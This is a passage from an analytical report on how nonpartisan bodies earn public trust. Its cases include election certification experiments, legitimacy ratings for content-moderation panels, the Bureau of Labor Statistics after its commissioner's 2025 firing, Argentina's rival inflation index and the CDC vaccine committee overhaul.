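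These surveys measured trust in general, so they can't show how many people would accept an official's defense of the count just after their own candidate lost.

Officials could also tell the public more about how rival parties already supervise elections. In many places, teams from both parties process postal ballots or audit results. In *Humans In the Loop*, Merivaki, a researcher at Georgetown University, examined more than 60,000 social media posts by election officials between August and December 2024. About 16% of state officials' posts tried to build trust, but only 3.3% explicitly mentioned bipartisan procedures. Among local officials, the figures were about 6% and less than 1%. Merivaki sees an opportunity in this gap but says experiments must still test whether bipartisan messages reduce partisan disagreement about the count.

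### An experiment on nonpartisan certification

In *Can Institutional Reform Protect Election Certification?*, Butler and Harden (2024) started from politicians' incentives rather than voters' trust. A politician whose supporters think an election was stolen may lose their approval by certifying it. Vice President Mike Pence's approval among Republicans, for instance, fell from around 90% to 77% after he refused to block the 2020 result. If a nonpartisan commission certified elections, politicians could complain about a result but not block it.

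In early 2023 the researchers tested this idea on 314 Americans who thought that Trump had won the 2020 election or that the winner was still unknown. Participants read a story about a fictional secretary of state named Whitaker. The story varied whether Whitaker called the election fair or stolen, and whether Whitaker or a nonpartisan commission certified it. The result became official in every version.

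Participants approved of Whitaker most when Whitaker called the election stolen and the commission certified it. Approval was lower in the other three versions, with no clear differences among them, so calling the election stolen did not clearly help Whitaker when Whitaker then certified it. The commission therefore seems to protect politicians from their supporters' anger, which might make them less likely to obstruct a transfer of power.

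However, the experiment measured approval of a politician, not belief in the count or acceptance of the commission's verdict. The reform could lower trust. Butler and Harden acknowledge that politicians might allege fraud more often if they could leave certification to someone else, and voters would take those allegations as cues from political elites. Butler and Harden think the reform is still worthwhile because allegations do less harm than an official's refusal to certify. That argument is reasonable if the aim is to protect the result, but weaker if the aim is to persuade the losing side.

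The same survey asked 1,013 Americans whether they preferred elected partisan officials or an appointed nonpartisan commission to oversee elections. The commission was preferred by 71% of Democrats, 72% of Republicans and 74% of those who thought the 2020 election was stolen. This agreement is unusually broad, but respondents stated their preference before any commission had ruled against them. The question also did not include a bipartisan board as an option or say who would appoint the supposedly neutral members. In Wisconsin, Republicans came to distrust a board that closely matched the survey's description of a nonpartisan commission.

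### Expertise and independence in other agencies

Experiments on government agencies suggest that insulation from politicians can increase legitimacy. In *Legitimizing Agencies*, Feinstein (2024) had participants read about policy decisions and varied who made the decisions and how. Participants saw agencies as more legitimate when politically insulated experts made the decisions, but greater involvement by the president did not increase perceived legitimacy.

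A companion study, *Presidential Administration and the Accountability Illusion*, asked nearly 5,400 people how accountable various agencies were "to people like you". Neither presidential control nor independence made agencies seem more accountable. So people may accept that independent experts have the right to decide, but not feel that those experts answer to them.

Expertise also helped outside the United States. Rimkutė's *Citizens perceptions of the legitimacy of independent agencies* reports an experiment in which expertise made the European Food Safety Authority seem more legitimate to Dutch citizens, while a bad reputation made it seem less so. A nonpartisan body may therefore need visible expertise as well as neutral members, and opponents can undo some of the benefit by damaging its reputation.

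### Panels that judge misleading posts

The most direct comparison of political balance, expertise and automation comes from research on social media. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) asked 3,000 Americans to rate panels that would decide whether posts were harmfully misleading. Participants imagined that they disagreed with a panel's decision, then rated on a seven-point scale how fair and trustworthy the panel was and whether it should have the authority to decide.

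| Who decides | Average legitimacy (1–7) |
|---|---|
| Three experts in the subject | 4.2 |
| Three professional fact-checkers | 4.1 |
| Three journalists | 3.7 |
| Three laypeople, politically balanced | 3.6 |
| Three laypeople from a nationally representative pool | 3.4 |
| Three users of the platform | 3.2 |
| A computer algorithm | 3.0 |
| A coin flip | 2.8 |
| The head of the company | 2.8 |

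These ratings are for panels whose members did not discuss the posts, and for laypeople who had not passed a knowledge test. Political balance raised a lay panel's rating by about 0.5 points compared with a panel of platform users, but by less than 0.2 compared with a representative panel. Expertise had a larger effect than political balance. Ratings also rose when a lay panel grew from three members to 30, and when its members had to pass a test of news knowledge, but increasing the panel further to 3,000 members did not raise them.

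Discussion raised the ratings of most panels but did almost nothing for a small, politically balanced one. Participants may have expected its members to argue along party lines, as Wisconsin's commissioners often did. Balanced and representative lay panels both reached about 4.2 when they had 30 members, a knowledge test and discussion, as high as subject experts who did not confer. Political balance was no longer an advantage once a panel had these features.

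Republicans rated experts lower than Democrats did, but still above basic lay panels. They preferred the best lay panels to the best expert panels, whereas Democrats preferred the expert panels. A platform that chose either kind would please one party more than the other, but a large, qualified lay panel might be the better compromise because it gained legitimacy in both parties.

Participants saw no actual decisions, though, and none had a post of their own labelled misleading. The balanced panels consisted of ordinary citizens, not party appointees who consult their leaders before voting. The results are therefore weak evidence of how people would react to a board like Wisconsin's.

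A smaller experiment did show people specific decisions. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) showed about 100 Facebook users posts that a moderator had supposedly removed or left up, and randomly varied both the decision and who had made it. Expert panels scored about 1.8 points higher than algorithms on a 20-point legitimacy scale. Moving from complete disagreement with a decision to complete agreement raised the score by about 7.4 points, about four times as much. As in Tyler's experiments, the procedure (here, who made the decision) mattered much less than the outcome.

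In the same study, 51% of participants called the algorithm the most impartial decision-maker, but only 30% called it the most trustworthy. Many doubted that it could understand context, and some wanted human oversight or a right of appeal. Martel and colleagues suggest that expert or lay panels could set the standards for training and testing algorithms, which might give automated decisions some of the panels' legitimacy. Their experiment did not test this arrangement, and its participants rated a generic "computer algorithm" in 2023, before most people had seen a chatbot check a post.

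## The Bureau of Labor Statistics after its commissioner was fired

A nonpartisan body reassures only people who believe it is neutral, and a president can undermine that belief more effectively than most people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes monthly US figures for jobs, unemployment and inflation. Career staff produce them, and the commissioner is the agency's only political appointee. On 1 August 2025, President Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, hours after a weak jobs report and called the figures rigged. The report had also sharply lowered two earlier monthly figures, which can look suspicious to people who don't know how the BLS calculates them.

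### How the BLS counts jobs and why it revises the count

The jobs figure comes from a survey of about 121,000 businesses and government agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. The BLS asks each employer how many people were on its payroll in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month.
2. It compares the replies with the same employers' replies from the month before, and uses the difference to estimate the change in employment nationwide.
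3. It adds an estimate for businesses too new to be in the survey or already closed, and removes seasonal patterns such as ski resorts hiring for the winter.
4. It publishes a first figure after only 10 to 16 days of collecting replies, usually on the first Friday of the next month.
5. It recalculates that figure in each of the following two months as late replies arrive. Once a year it also corrects the series against tax records that cover nearly all employers.

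In 2024 about 60% of participating employers replied in time for the first figure, 89% for the second and 91% for the third. The BLS could avoid most revisions by waiting two months, but businesses and the central bank want the figure sooner.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2025), the report that preceded the firing, put July's gain at 73,000 jobs and made these corrections:

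| Month in 2025 | Job growth as previously published | Job growth after revision |
|---|---|---|
| May | 144,000 | 19,000 |
| June | 147,000 | 14,000 |

Together the two revisions removed 258,000 jobs, or about 0.16% of the roughly 158 million on American payrolls. Monthly growth is a small difference between two huge totals, so an error that is tiny relative to the total can erase nearly all the reported growth. Almost half of the correction came from government employers, mostly state and local schools, which often reply late.

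Revisions this large are rare. Since 2003 the first and third figures have differed by an average of 51,000 jobs. According to The Journalist's Resource, the BLS had last cut a reported gain by more than half in 2007. Upward and downward revisions nearly cancel out, leaving an average increase of 9,000 jobs, so the errors do not consistently favor whoever is in power.

### The firing and the search for a successor

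Trump wrote that the numbers were "RIGGED in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad". He also accused McEntarfer, whom Joe Biden had appointed, of faking figures before the 2024 election to help Kamala Harris. As evidence, he cited two times the BLS had overstated job growth, by about 818,000 and 112,000 jobs. But the BLS had announced both corrections before that election, when they could only hurt Harris.

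McEntarfer also had little opportunity to rig the estimates. According to the American Statistical Association's *Statements Supporting Objective Official Statistics* (2025), the commissioner does not help produce them and first sees them shortly before release. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that many of the agency's nearly 2,000 employees handle the data, so a conspiracy would be very hard to organise.

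Administrations had removed the heads of statistical agencies before, with less publicity. In 2005 Larry Greenfeld lost the top job at the Bureau of Justice Statistics after refusing to alter a summary of findings about traffic stops, and the American Statistical Association could find only about eight articles on the case. McEntarfer's firing was on the front pages for days, so the accusation reached far more people.

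Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the BLS, then withdrew the nomination when some Republicans objected. William Wiatrowski, a longtime deputy commissioner, ran the agency in the meantime. *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) reported that the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August 2026. Matsumoto joined the BLS in 2015 but was working at the White House when Trump chose him. He told senators that career staff would approve any change of method, and that the BLS would announce it in advance with the research behind it.

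Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, welcomed the choice but feared that the administration would move statisticians into a new category of federal employee that is easier to dismiss. The agency's accuracy also faces threats unrelated to rigging. More than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026, and it has cut the number of prices it collects. A 43-day government shutdown also prevented it from ever publishing an unemployment rate for October 2025, the first such gap in its history.

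After the firing, any commissioner has a reason to avoid reporting bad news, so a strong jobs figure is less convincing than it used to be. If the agency reports a poor figure anyway, that is now stronger evidence that it is still independent. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the White House controls the figures, and assumes that in a month when employment fell, an independent agency would report the loss 90% of the time and a controlled one 20%. One reported loss should then lower the reader's suspicion to 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.90), or about 18%.

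The BLS has since published several such figures. The bureau announced its largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's firing on the day the Senate confirmed Matsumoto. In December 2026 it reported that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, and it lowered its figures for the two previous months by 78,000 jobs, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Reporters have found no evidence of manipulation under either commissioner.

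### Republicans and Democrats change places

In the summer of 2026 the polling centre AP-NORC (2026) and USAFacts, a nonprofit that publishes government data, asked 1,036 Americans how much they trusted federal agencies for information about the government. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) compares their answers with those from two earlier polls:

| At least moderate trust in federal agencies' information | 2020 (Trump president) | 2024 (Biden president) | 2026 (Trump president) |
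|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 48% | 26% | 49% |
| Independents | 35% | 37% | 41% |
| Democrats | 56% | 72% | 41% |

Between 2024 and 2026 the two parties moved in opposite directions, as they do in the winner effect after elections. A change in how agencies collect data could hardly have caused these opposite shifts. Who controls the agencies is a much more likely explanation.

Answers to another question in the poll support this. The share of Republicans who thought the president's political beliefs had a large influence on federal information rose from 45% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, even as Republicans' trust in that information increased. Many people may object less to political influence than to influence by the other party.

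But control of the presidency can't be the whole explanation. Trump was also president in 2020, and Democrats then trusted federal agencies more than Republicans did. YouGov found that 54% of Democrats trusted the government's economic data in March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, but only 22% did about a year later. Something during his second term seems to have lowered their trust. The firing is an obvious candidate, but so are the mass layoffs of federal workers and the disputes over health agencies.

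The Republican recovery was also shallow. The share of Republicans with "a great deal" or "quite a bit" of trust rose only from 8% to 9%, while the Democratic share fell from 30% to 12%. (A summary slide in the AP-NORC report mistakenly applies this label to the larger figures in the table.) Among all adults, high trust fell from 18% to 11%, the largest drop among 15 sources, according to USAFacts' *America's public data has a trust problem. Now what?* (2026). A change of president can evidently drive away many of an agency's strongest supporters in one party without attracting many in the other.

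The poll can't show that McEntarfer's firing caused any of this, because its questions were about federal agencies in general. The share of people with high trust in federal information about jobs and unemployment fell from 25% to 15%, but it fell just as far for information about abortion and nearly as far for the environment, subjects the BLS does not cover. Brookings' *Restoring trust in economic statistics* cites surveys of NORC's household panel taken closer to the firing. In those, the share of people who thought federal statistics were generally accurate fell from 40% in June 2025 to 32% in September, though other events in those three months could have contributed.

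The wording of a question can also make the partisan gap appear or disappear. In March 2026 SSRS (2026), another polling firm, asked about trust in "federal statistics", giving the unemployment rate, the population count and obesity statistics as examples. It found that 53% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats tended to trust them. Weeks earlier, YouGov had asked about economic data reported by the federal government and found that 67% of Republicans and 22% of Democrats trusted it. Differences in how the firms recruit respondents are unlikely to explain why one found a gap of 3 points and the other a gap of 45. More probably, the mention of the government in YouGov's question made people think of Trump. If so, many Democrats distrust the administration more than the statistics, and the BLS would gain from keeping its distance from the White House.

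### Estimating what trust in the BLS is worth

In *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the cost of the damage. They used an *event study*, which involves comparing a measure just before and just after an event and trying to remove the effect of anything else that happened at the same time. Their measure, the Economic Policy Uncertainty Index, tracks how often American newspapers publish articles containing terms related to uncertainty about economic policy.

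| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Average index in the week before the firing | 251.2 |
| Average index in the week from 1 August | 378.0 |
| Rise | 126.8 |
| Rise after subtracting the predicted effect of the job revisions | 118.4 |
| Part of the rise credited to the firing (18.6%) | 22.0 |

To turn 22 points into dollars, the researchers borrowed a result from earlier work by Bloom and others, in which a 90-point rise lasting a month went with a 1.1% fall in industrial production. They scaled this down to 22 points and one week, and applied the percentage to the whole American economy of about $31.1 trillion a year:

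(22.0 ÷ 90) × 1.1% × (12 ÷ 52) × $31.1 trillion ≈ $19.3 billion

The BLS's annual budget was $704 million, so Bloom and colleagues estimated the benefit of preserving trust at about $25 for every $1 of budget.

The estimate depends heavily on how much of the rise the firing caused. The 18.6% is the share of news articles mentioning "uncertainty" that also mentioned McEntarfer or the BLS (47 of 253). The upper bound instead compares the number of articles naming McEntarfer with the number naming Adriana Kugler, a Federal Reserve governor who announced her resignation the same day. That method attributes 70% of the rise to the firing and raises the cost to $73 billion, or about $104 per dollar of budget. But it ignores all other news, including the new tariffs Trump had ordered the night before.

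The conversion into output matters as much. Industrial production usually swings more than the economy as a whole, so applying its percentage fall to all output probably exaggerates the loss. The earlier research also estimated a 0.35% fall in employment. If output fell by only that much, the cost would be about $6 billion, or $9 per dollar. But the original calculation counts only one week of extra uncertainty, and a full month would cost $84 billion.

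A deeper weakness is that the researchers never observed a business cancelling an investment. The index counts newspaper articles, so a firing that fills the front pages raises it almost automatically. The link from the index to output comes from past episodes, including crises that hurt the economy in other ways too. (Groshen, one of the researchers, is also a former head of the agency whose value they were estimating.)

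The firing very probably had some cost, but $25 is one figure in a wide range. The calculation also divides the cost of one loss of trust by the agency's entire budget, so it doesn't mean that Congress would gain $25 by giving the BLS another dollar.

Bloom and colleagues consider their estimate conservative, partly because markets and businesses kept using BLS data. O'Neill would call this continued use active trust, but would also ask whether the users had an alternative. Private companies publish jobs and price figures, but these are usually narrower than the official ones and often rely on them.

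### Whether admitting uncertainty lowers trust

An agency accused of rigging its figures might hesitate to say that they are uncertain. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Some participants saw a figure on its own, some saw it with a numerical range, and others read a statement in words that the figure was uncertain.

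People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when researchers expressed it in words. The Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news* reports that the best format called the figure an estimate and gave its range. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) found much the same for pandemic statistics in an international experiment with 10,519 people. A range may be safer than words because readers can see how wrong the figure could be, while readers told only that "this figure is uncertain" are left to imagine the worst. Similarly, reporting exact numbers of discrepancies did little harm in Jaffe and colleagues' experiments on election audits.

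The BLS did publish a guide to its margin of error on 1 August 2025, but put it in the answers to frequently asked questions at the back of the report. Edgeworth Economics' *The 258k Employment Revision in the BLS Jobs Report* calculated that July's gain of 73,000 jobs had a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 89,500 to a gain of 235,500. The same margin around the original figure for May would run from a loss of 18,500 to a gain of 306,500, and June's range would be almost identical. The revised figures, 19,000 for May and 14,000 for June, fall inside those ranges. People who had seen the ranges beforehand would have had less reason to suspect the revisions.

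This margin covers the error from surveying only a sample of employers, not the error from late replies, so some future revisions could fall outside it. The experiments also left a political risk untested, because nobody was attacking the figures that participants saw. A range that runs from a loss of jobs to a strong gain would let each party quote the end it prefers, and a hostile politician could cite it as proof that the BLS doesn't know what is happening.

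Americans say they want this kind of openness. In the AP-NORC poll, 71% called it very or extremely important that factual information include an explanation of how it was gathered. Openness may also matter more than who does the checking, since only 19% said they were very or extremely likely to consider information factual because federal agencies had verified it, and 9% said the same of an AI bot or agent.

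Since 2008 the authority that oversees Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has answered to Parliament rather than to ministers. In a 2023 survey by the research institute NatCen, nearly nine in ten people who gave an opinion trusted ONS statistics, but only about seven in ten thought the statistics were free from political interference. Some people therefore seem to trust the figures while suspecting interference, as many Republicans did in the AP-NORC poll.

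Britain's high level of trust does not prove that its legal arrangements work better, because American pollsters ask different questions and NatCen's percentages exclude everyone without an opinion. Independence did not guarantee accuracy either. In October 2023 the ONS temporarily stopped publishing its main employment estimates because too few households were answering its survey.

### Argentina's rival price index

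In Argentina, suspicion of the official figures was justified. In 2007 Néstor Kirchner's government removed a senior statistician whose high inflation figures were inconvenient ahead of a presidential election in which Kirchner's wife was a candidate. The statistician's replacement reported lower inflation figures.

The economist Alberto Cavallo, then a graduate student in the United States, responded by writing software that copied prices from supermarket websites every day and turned them into a rival index. His *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013) compared such indexes with official inflation in five Latin American countries between October 2007 and March 2011. The two measures roughly matched in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. In Argentina, online inflation averaged about 20% a year and official inflation about 8%. Over three years, prices would rise by about 73% at the online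 rate and 26% at the official rate.

The four other countries made the result persuasive, because if supermarket websites exaggerated inflation, the index should have been too high there as well. Automation also helped by letting one researcher abroad collect thousands of prices that the government could not easily suppress. The government could more easily punish economists inside Argentina, and in 2011 it fined several firms for publishing their own estimates.

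A rival to the American jobs figure would be harder to build than a rival inflation index. Anyone can look up a supermarket's prices, but payroll records are confidential, and payroll processors see only their own clients' records. Even for inflation, online prices leave out many services.

Argentine households kept using the official inflation index after they learned it was biased, but they corrected for the bias they expected, roughly in line with Bayes' rule. Cavallo, Guillermo Cruces and Ricardo Perez-Truglia found this in *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (2016), using both the history of the manipulation and a survey experiment that gave people official or unofficial inflation figures. A household that thought official inflation was 12 points too low, for example, could read a published 8% as 20%, and a rise to 10% as 22%.

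A biased verifier can therefore still be informative if its bias is constant and people know roughly how large it is. Argentines had rival estimates to help them gauge the bias, but Americans disagree about whether there is any. In YouGov's poll, 62% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans thought the government underestimates unemployment. If the BLS reports a rate of 4%, a Democrat might assume the true rate is 6% while a Republican accepts the 4%. They would disagree about how bad unemployment is, but both could conclude that it was getting worse if the published rate rose to 5%.

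## The CDC and its vaccine advisers

Parents can't correct vaccine advice for the bias they expect, as Argentine households could with official inflation figures, because the advice is usually a yes or no and few parents could repeat the studies behind it. In the United States most of this advice comes from a federal agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had long campaigned against vaccines, removed all 17 outside experts on the committee that advises the CDC and chose new ones. Kennedy argued that only replacing the whole committee could restore public confidence in vaccine science. Polls from before and after the change give a rough test of that prediction.

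### What the CDC certifies

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a vaccine, and the CDC decides who should get it and at what age. The CDC can recommend a vaccine for all children or only for those at high risk, or it can leave the choice to each family and its doctor, which it calls "shared clinical decision-making".

Most of the work behind these verdicts falls to the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, founded in 1964. IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) outlines how it normally operates:

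1. Working groups review the evidence and draft proposals.
2. The full committee examines the evidence in public.
3. Its members vote on a recommendation.
4. The CDC's director decides whether to adopt it.

In the second step, members consider a vaccine's benefits, harms, cost and fairness, and how acceptable people will find it. Two honest panels could read the same trials and give different advice, so a vaccine recommendation is more like a football referee's ruling on a reckless tackle than a tennis line call.

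The verdicts also affect people who don't believe them. *What Trump's Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines* (Mosbergen, 2026) says that the federal schedule influences what insurers cover and which vaccines states require for school. Since 1993 the committee has also decided which vaccines the Vaccines for Children programme provides free to children from poorer families.

### Trust in the CDC since 2020

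The health research organisation KFF (2026) regularly asks Americans how much they trust the CDC to provide reliable information about vaccines. It counts people as trusting the agency if they answer "a great deal" or "a fair amount". The table combines KFF's report with summaries of its data from TechTarget and the Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust, with even some Republicans wary*.

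| KFF poll | Democrats who trust the CDC on vaccines | Republicans who do | Who was in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 88% | 40% | Biden administration |
| April 2025 | about 70% | 51% | Kennedy, with the old committee |
| January 2026 | 55% | 43% | Kennedy, with the new committee |

In March 2020, roughly 85% of people in each party trusted the CDC. But that question was about the new coronavirus, and KFF warns that its wording has changed over the years. Some of the Republican decline between 2020 and 2023 may therefore reflect people who already doubted vaccines in 2020 but trusted the CDC's information about the virus.

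By July 2026 about half of adults trusted the CDC on vaccines, according to KFF's polling dashboard, and similar shares of Democrats and Republicans trusted the CDC or the FDA for health information in general. The gap between the parties on vaccines fell from 48 points in 2023 to 12 points in January 2026, mainly because Democrats lost trust.

### Reversals during the pandemic

The CDC changed its advice several times during the pandemic. In early 2020 it advised healthy people against wearing masks, and in April it recommended cloth ones. In May 2021 it said that vaccinated people could stop wearing masks in most indoor places, but in July, as the Delta variant spread, it asked them to wear masks indoors again in much of the country. That December it cut the recommended isolation period for infected people without symptoms from ten days to five.

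An agency should change its advice when the evidence changes. But people who heard the first version stated with confidence could reasonably conclude that the agency had been careless or was responding to pressure. The CDC had the same problem the Bureau of Labor Statistics has when it revises its job numbers, because a correction looks worse to people who didn't know one might come.

The reversals alone can't explain the partisan gap, though. Democrats and Republicans received the same changing advice, yet in September 2023 Democrats trusted the CDC about as much as they had in March 2020, while Republican trust had fallen by half. Hostile statements by Republican leaders and anger at mask and vaccine mandates probably contributed. The reversals may have damaged trust most among people whose leaders were already explaining them in ways that cast suspicion on the CDC.

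### The new committee and the courts

In September 2025 the new committee recommended that children under four no longer receive a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here’s What to Know*). The committee later weakened the recommendations on COVID-19 vaccines and on hepatitis B vaccines for newborns. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of diseases covered by routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11 without consulting even the new committee.

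On 16 March a federal judge, Brian Murphy, blocked the shorter schedule, set aside the new committee's votes and barred 13 of Kennedy's appointees from serving. Murphy found that Kennedy had broken a law requiring balanced advisory panels and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). The administration appealed only the decision on the appointees. At a hearing in October, the appeals court's chief judge said that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to bar them. The committee had not met since March.

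On 10 August, President Trump signed an executive order that called for similar cuts to the schedule and for splitting the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine into three separate shots. Legal experts told Mosbergen that such an order can't change the schedule by itself. The schedule in force that month still dated from July 2025 and recommended routine vaccines against 16 diseases, though a parent who followed only the headlines could easily have thought it had already been cut.

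### Whether the new experts won over sceptics

Republican trust was 11 points higher in April 2025, under Kennedy, than in September 2023, but he had not yet replaced the committee. The change of president is a likelier explanation for the gain, as it was for trust in federal information in general. Seven months after Kennedy replaced the committee, Republican trust was 8 points lower. KFF's margin of error for each party is about 6 points, so the drop could be due to chance, but the poll shows no sign of a gain.

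Democrats' trust in the CDC fell by about 18 points before the advisory committee was replaced and another 15 afterward. The second fall is too large to be due to chance, but we can't tell how much of it the new committee caused, because the CDC also lost many staff in those months and announced the shorter schedule just before the January poll.

Kennedy had predicted that the schedule would "rebuild trust in public health". In KFF's January poll of 1,426 adults, about half had heard at least something about the change. Of these, 53% said it made them trust federal health agencies less and 14% said more. Among Republicans in this group, a quarter reported more trust, a quarter less, and half no effect. Even among supporters of Kennedy's movement, Make America Healthy Again, 28% reported more trust and 27% less.

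People are poor judges of why their own trust changes, and some Democrats may have used the question to express disapproval of Kennedy. That would not explain why Kennedy's supporters were so evenly divided.

A poll by Harvard researchers and the de Beaumont Foundation found a much steeper fall. Between 2025 and 2026, trust in the CDC's health recommendations fell from 92% to 34% among Democrats and rose from 63% to 67% among Republicans, according to OrthoAtlanta's *Trust In CDC Plummets Under Trump Administration, New Poll Shows*. The two polls may differ because KFF asked about information, which career scientists largely produce, while Harvard asked about recommendations, which Kennedy was visibly changing. Both found a large loss of trust among Democrats and at most a slight gain among Republicans.

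PBS's *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC’s public health recommendations* reports that 80% of Republicans in the Harvard poll approved of the federal health agencies' actions since Trump's return, compared with 14% of Democrats. But people can approve of an agency's decisions and still doubt the agency. In KFF's poll, only 33% of Republicans were confident that federal health agencies act without outside interference. Kennedy had accused the old committee of being too close to drug companies, yet only 32% of Republican parents in an earlier KFF survey expected the changes to reduce those companies' influence on vaccine policy.

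The new committee's best-known votes narrowed existing vaccine recommendations. Both sceptics and people who trusted the old committee had expected this from Kennedy's appointees, so neither group had much reason to revise its view of vaccines. A panel chosen by a critic of vaccines could have persuaded sceptics by endorsing one, much as a losing candidate's concession can persuade supporters.

By O'Neill's standard, Democrats were right to trust the agency less if it had become less reliable. Demetre Daskalakis, who ran the CDC's immunisation centre until resigning in August 2025, now tells clinicians to check other sources before believing the agency's web pages, according to IDSA Reporter. (The Infectious Diseases Society of America, which publishes that site, is among the groups suing over the committee.)

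The public's beliefs about vaccines were far steadier than its trust in the CDC. In January 2026, 81% of adults, including at least eight in ten in each party, were confident that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is safe for children. KFF found the same share in May. Confidence in the hepatitis B vaccine was 70% in January, just after the CDC had stopped recommending it for all children, and 74% in May.

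### Candour about a vaccine's drawbacks

Health agencies often have to choose between describing a vaccine's drawbacks and offering general reassurance. In 2021 the political scientist Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues tested both approaches in experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some participants read specific favourable or unfavourable information about a COVID-19 vaccine, while others read vague descriptions.

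Disclosing the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered their trust and made them more likely to endorse conspiracy theories.

Disclosing a side effect can reduce vaccinations now but preserve trust that an agency may need later. Suppose that disclosure would reduce uptake of this year's vaccine by 5 people in every 100, and that hiding the side effect would reduce uptake of next year's vaccine by 20 in every 100 if the public found out. Hiding it would then lead to fewer vaccinations, on average, whenever the chance of discovery was above 25%. If the loss of trust affected several later vaccines, this would be true even at a lower chance of discovery.

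In these invented figures, every vaccination has the same value. In the first months of a pandemic, however, an early dose may save more lives than one given a year later, so an official could have a reason to stay vague. But Petersen's results suggest that vagueness doesn't lead to more vaccinations, which removes most of its appeal. There is also an ethical objection, since some people who decline after hearing about a side effect may be making a sensible choice.

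Kerr and colleagues compared persuasive and balanced messages in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (2022). Some British participants read a message arguing for COVID-19 vaccines, while others read one that set out the benefits and risks, described the quality of the evidence and corrected common misunderstandings in advance.

On average, participants found the two messages equally trustworthy and were equally willing to be vaccinated after reading either. But people who began with neutral or negative views of the vaccines, whom a distrusted agency most needs to reach, found the balanced message more trustworthy.

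Candour therefore reduced willingness in Petersen's experiments but not in Kerr's, probably because Kerr's balanced message put the risks beside the benefits, while Petersen's unfavourable version concentrated on drawbacks. However, in Kerr's second experiment, about nuclear power, participants found the balanced message more trustworthy, but the persuasive one produced more support for nuclear plants.

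Neither team followed people through a later vaccination campaign, so the long-term benefit of candour remains an inference from participants' answers shortly after reading the messages. As in the experiments on uncertain statistics, participants did not see a politician exploit what the messages disclosed. In practice, some parents would hear about a side effect only from someone exaggerating it.

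### Doctors and party leaders as messengers

Americans of both parties trust their own doctors more than the CDC. In a 2025 KFF poll, 83% of adults trusted their doctor at least a fair amount for information about vaccines. Parents trust pediatricians most. Even among parents who support Trump's or Kennedy's movement, more trust their child's pediatrician than trust Kennedy.

A doctor has advantages that no federal agency can copy. Patients can ask questions, and they can judge from past visits whether the doctor listened and gave reliable answers. O'Neill's hospital patients needed evidence they could understand, and a conversation provides it better than a consent form. Patients can also change doctors, so staying with one is better evidence of trust than obeying an agency with no competitor.

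People without such a doctor are more likely to believe myths about vaccines, according to a June 2026 KFF release. This doesn't prove that doctors correct the myths, because people who already distrust medicine may avoid doctors, and those without insurance or much education may have less access to both care and good information.

Politicians can also pass medical advice on to their supporters. CIDRAP's *US poll finds shifting vaccine trust amid health agency overhauls* describes a 2025 KFF poll in which Republicans trusted Trump and Kennedy on vaccines about as much as they trusted their own doctors. In the July 2026 dashboard, about six in ten Republicans trusted each man for health information, while no more than three in ten Democrats or independents did.

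*Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*, by Sophia Pink and colleagues, describes a survey experiment with such messengers from spring 2021. Unvaccinated Republicans who saw prominent Republicans endorse COVID-19 vaccines reported vaccination intentions 5.7% higher than those who saw a neutral message, and 7.0% higher than those who saw Democrats endorse the vaccines. Republicans who saw the Democratic endorsement also had more negative attitudes to the vaccine than those who saw the Republican one.

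The effect was modest, and the experiment measured intentions rather than vaccinations. It also depended on Republican leaders being willing to appear, which an agency can't count on. When the same leaders criticise vaccines, they discourage people from getting them. Doctors are a safer choice because people in both parties trust them and they don't have to win primary elections.

### When two certifiers contradict each other

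Several organisations now publish vaccine advice that competes with the CDC's. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends COVID-19 vaccines for all children aged 6 to 23 months, while the federal schedule leaves families and their doctors to decide whether healthy children should get them. In September 2025, California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed the West Coast Health Alliance to issue joint recommendations, and a group of northeastern states made a similar arrangement.

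The rivals also have weaknesses. All four western states had Democratic governors, so Republicans could distrust their advice as Democrats distrust Kennedy's. The medical societies aren't tied to a party, but they lack the committee's staff and legal powers. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called their recommendations a "Band-Aid", necessary but no long-term solution. The societies can't decide what the Vaccines for Children programme pays for, though private insurers promised in 2025 that, until the end of 2026, they would keep covering the vaccines recommended at the time of the promise.

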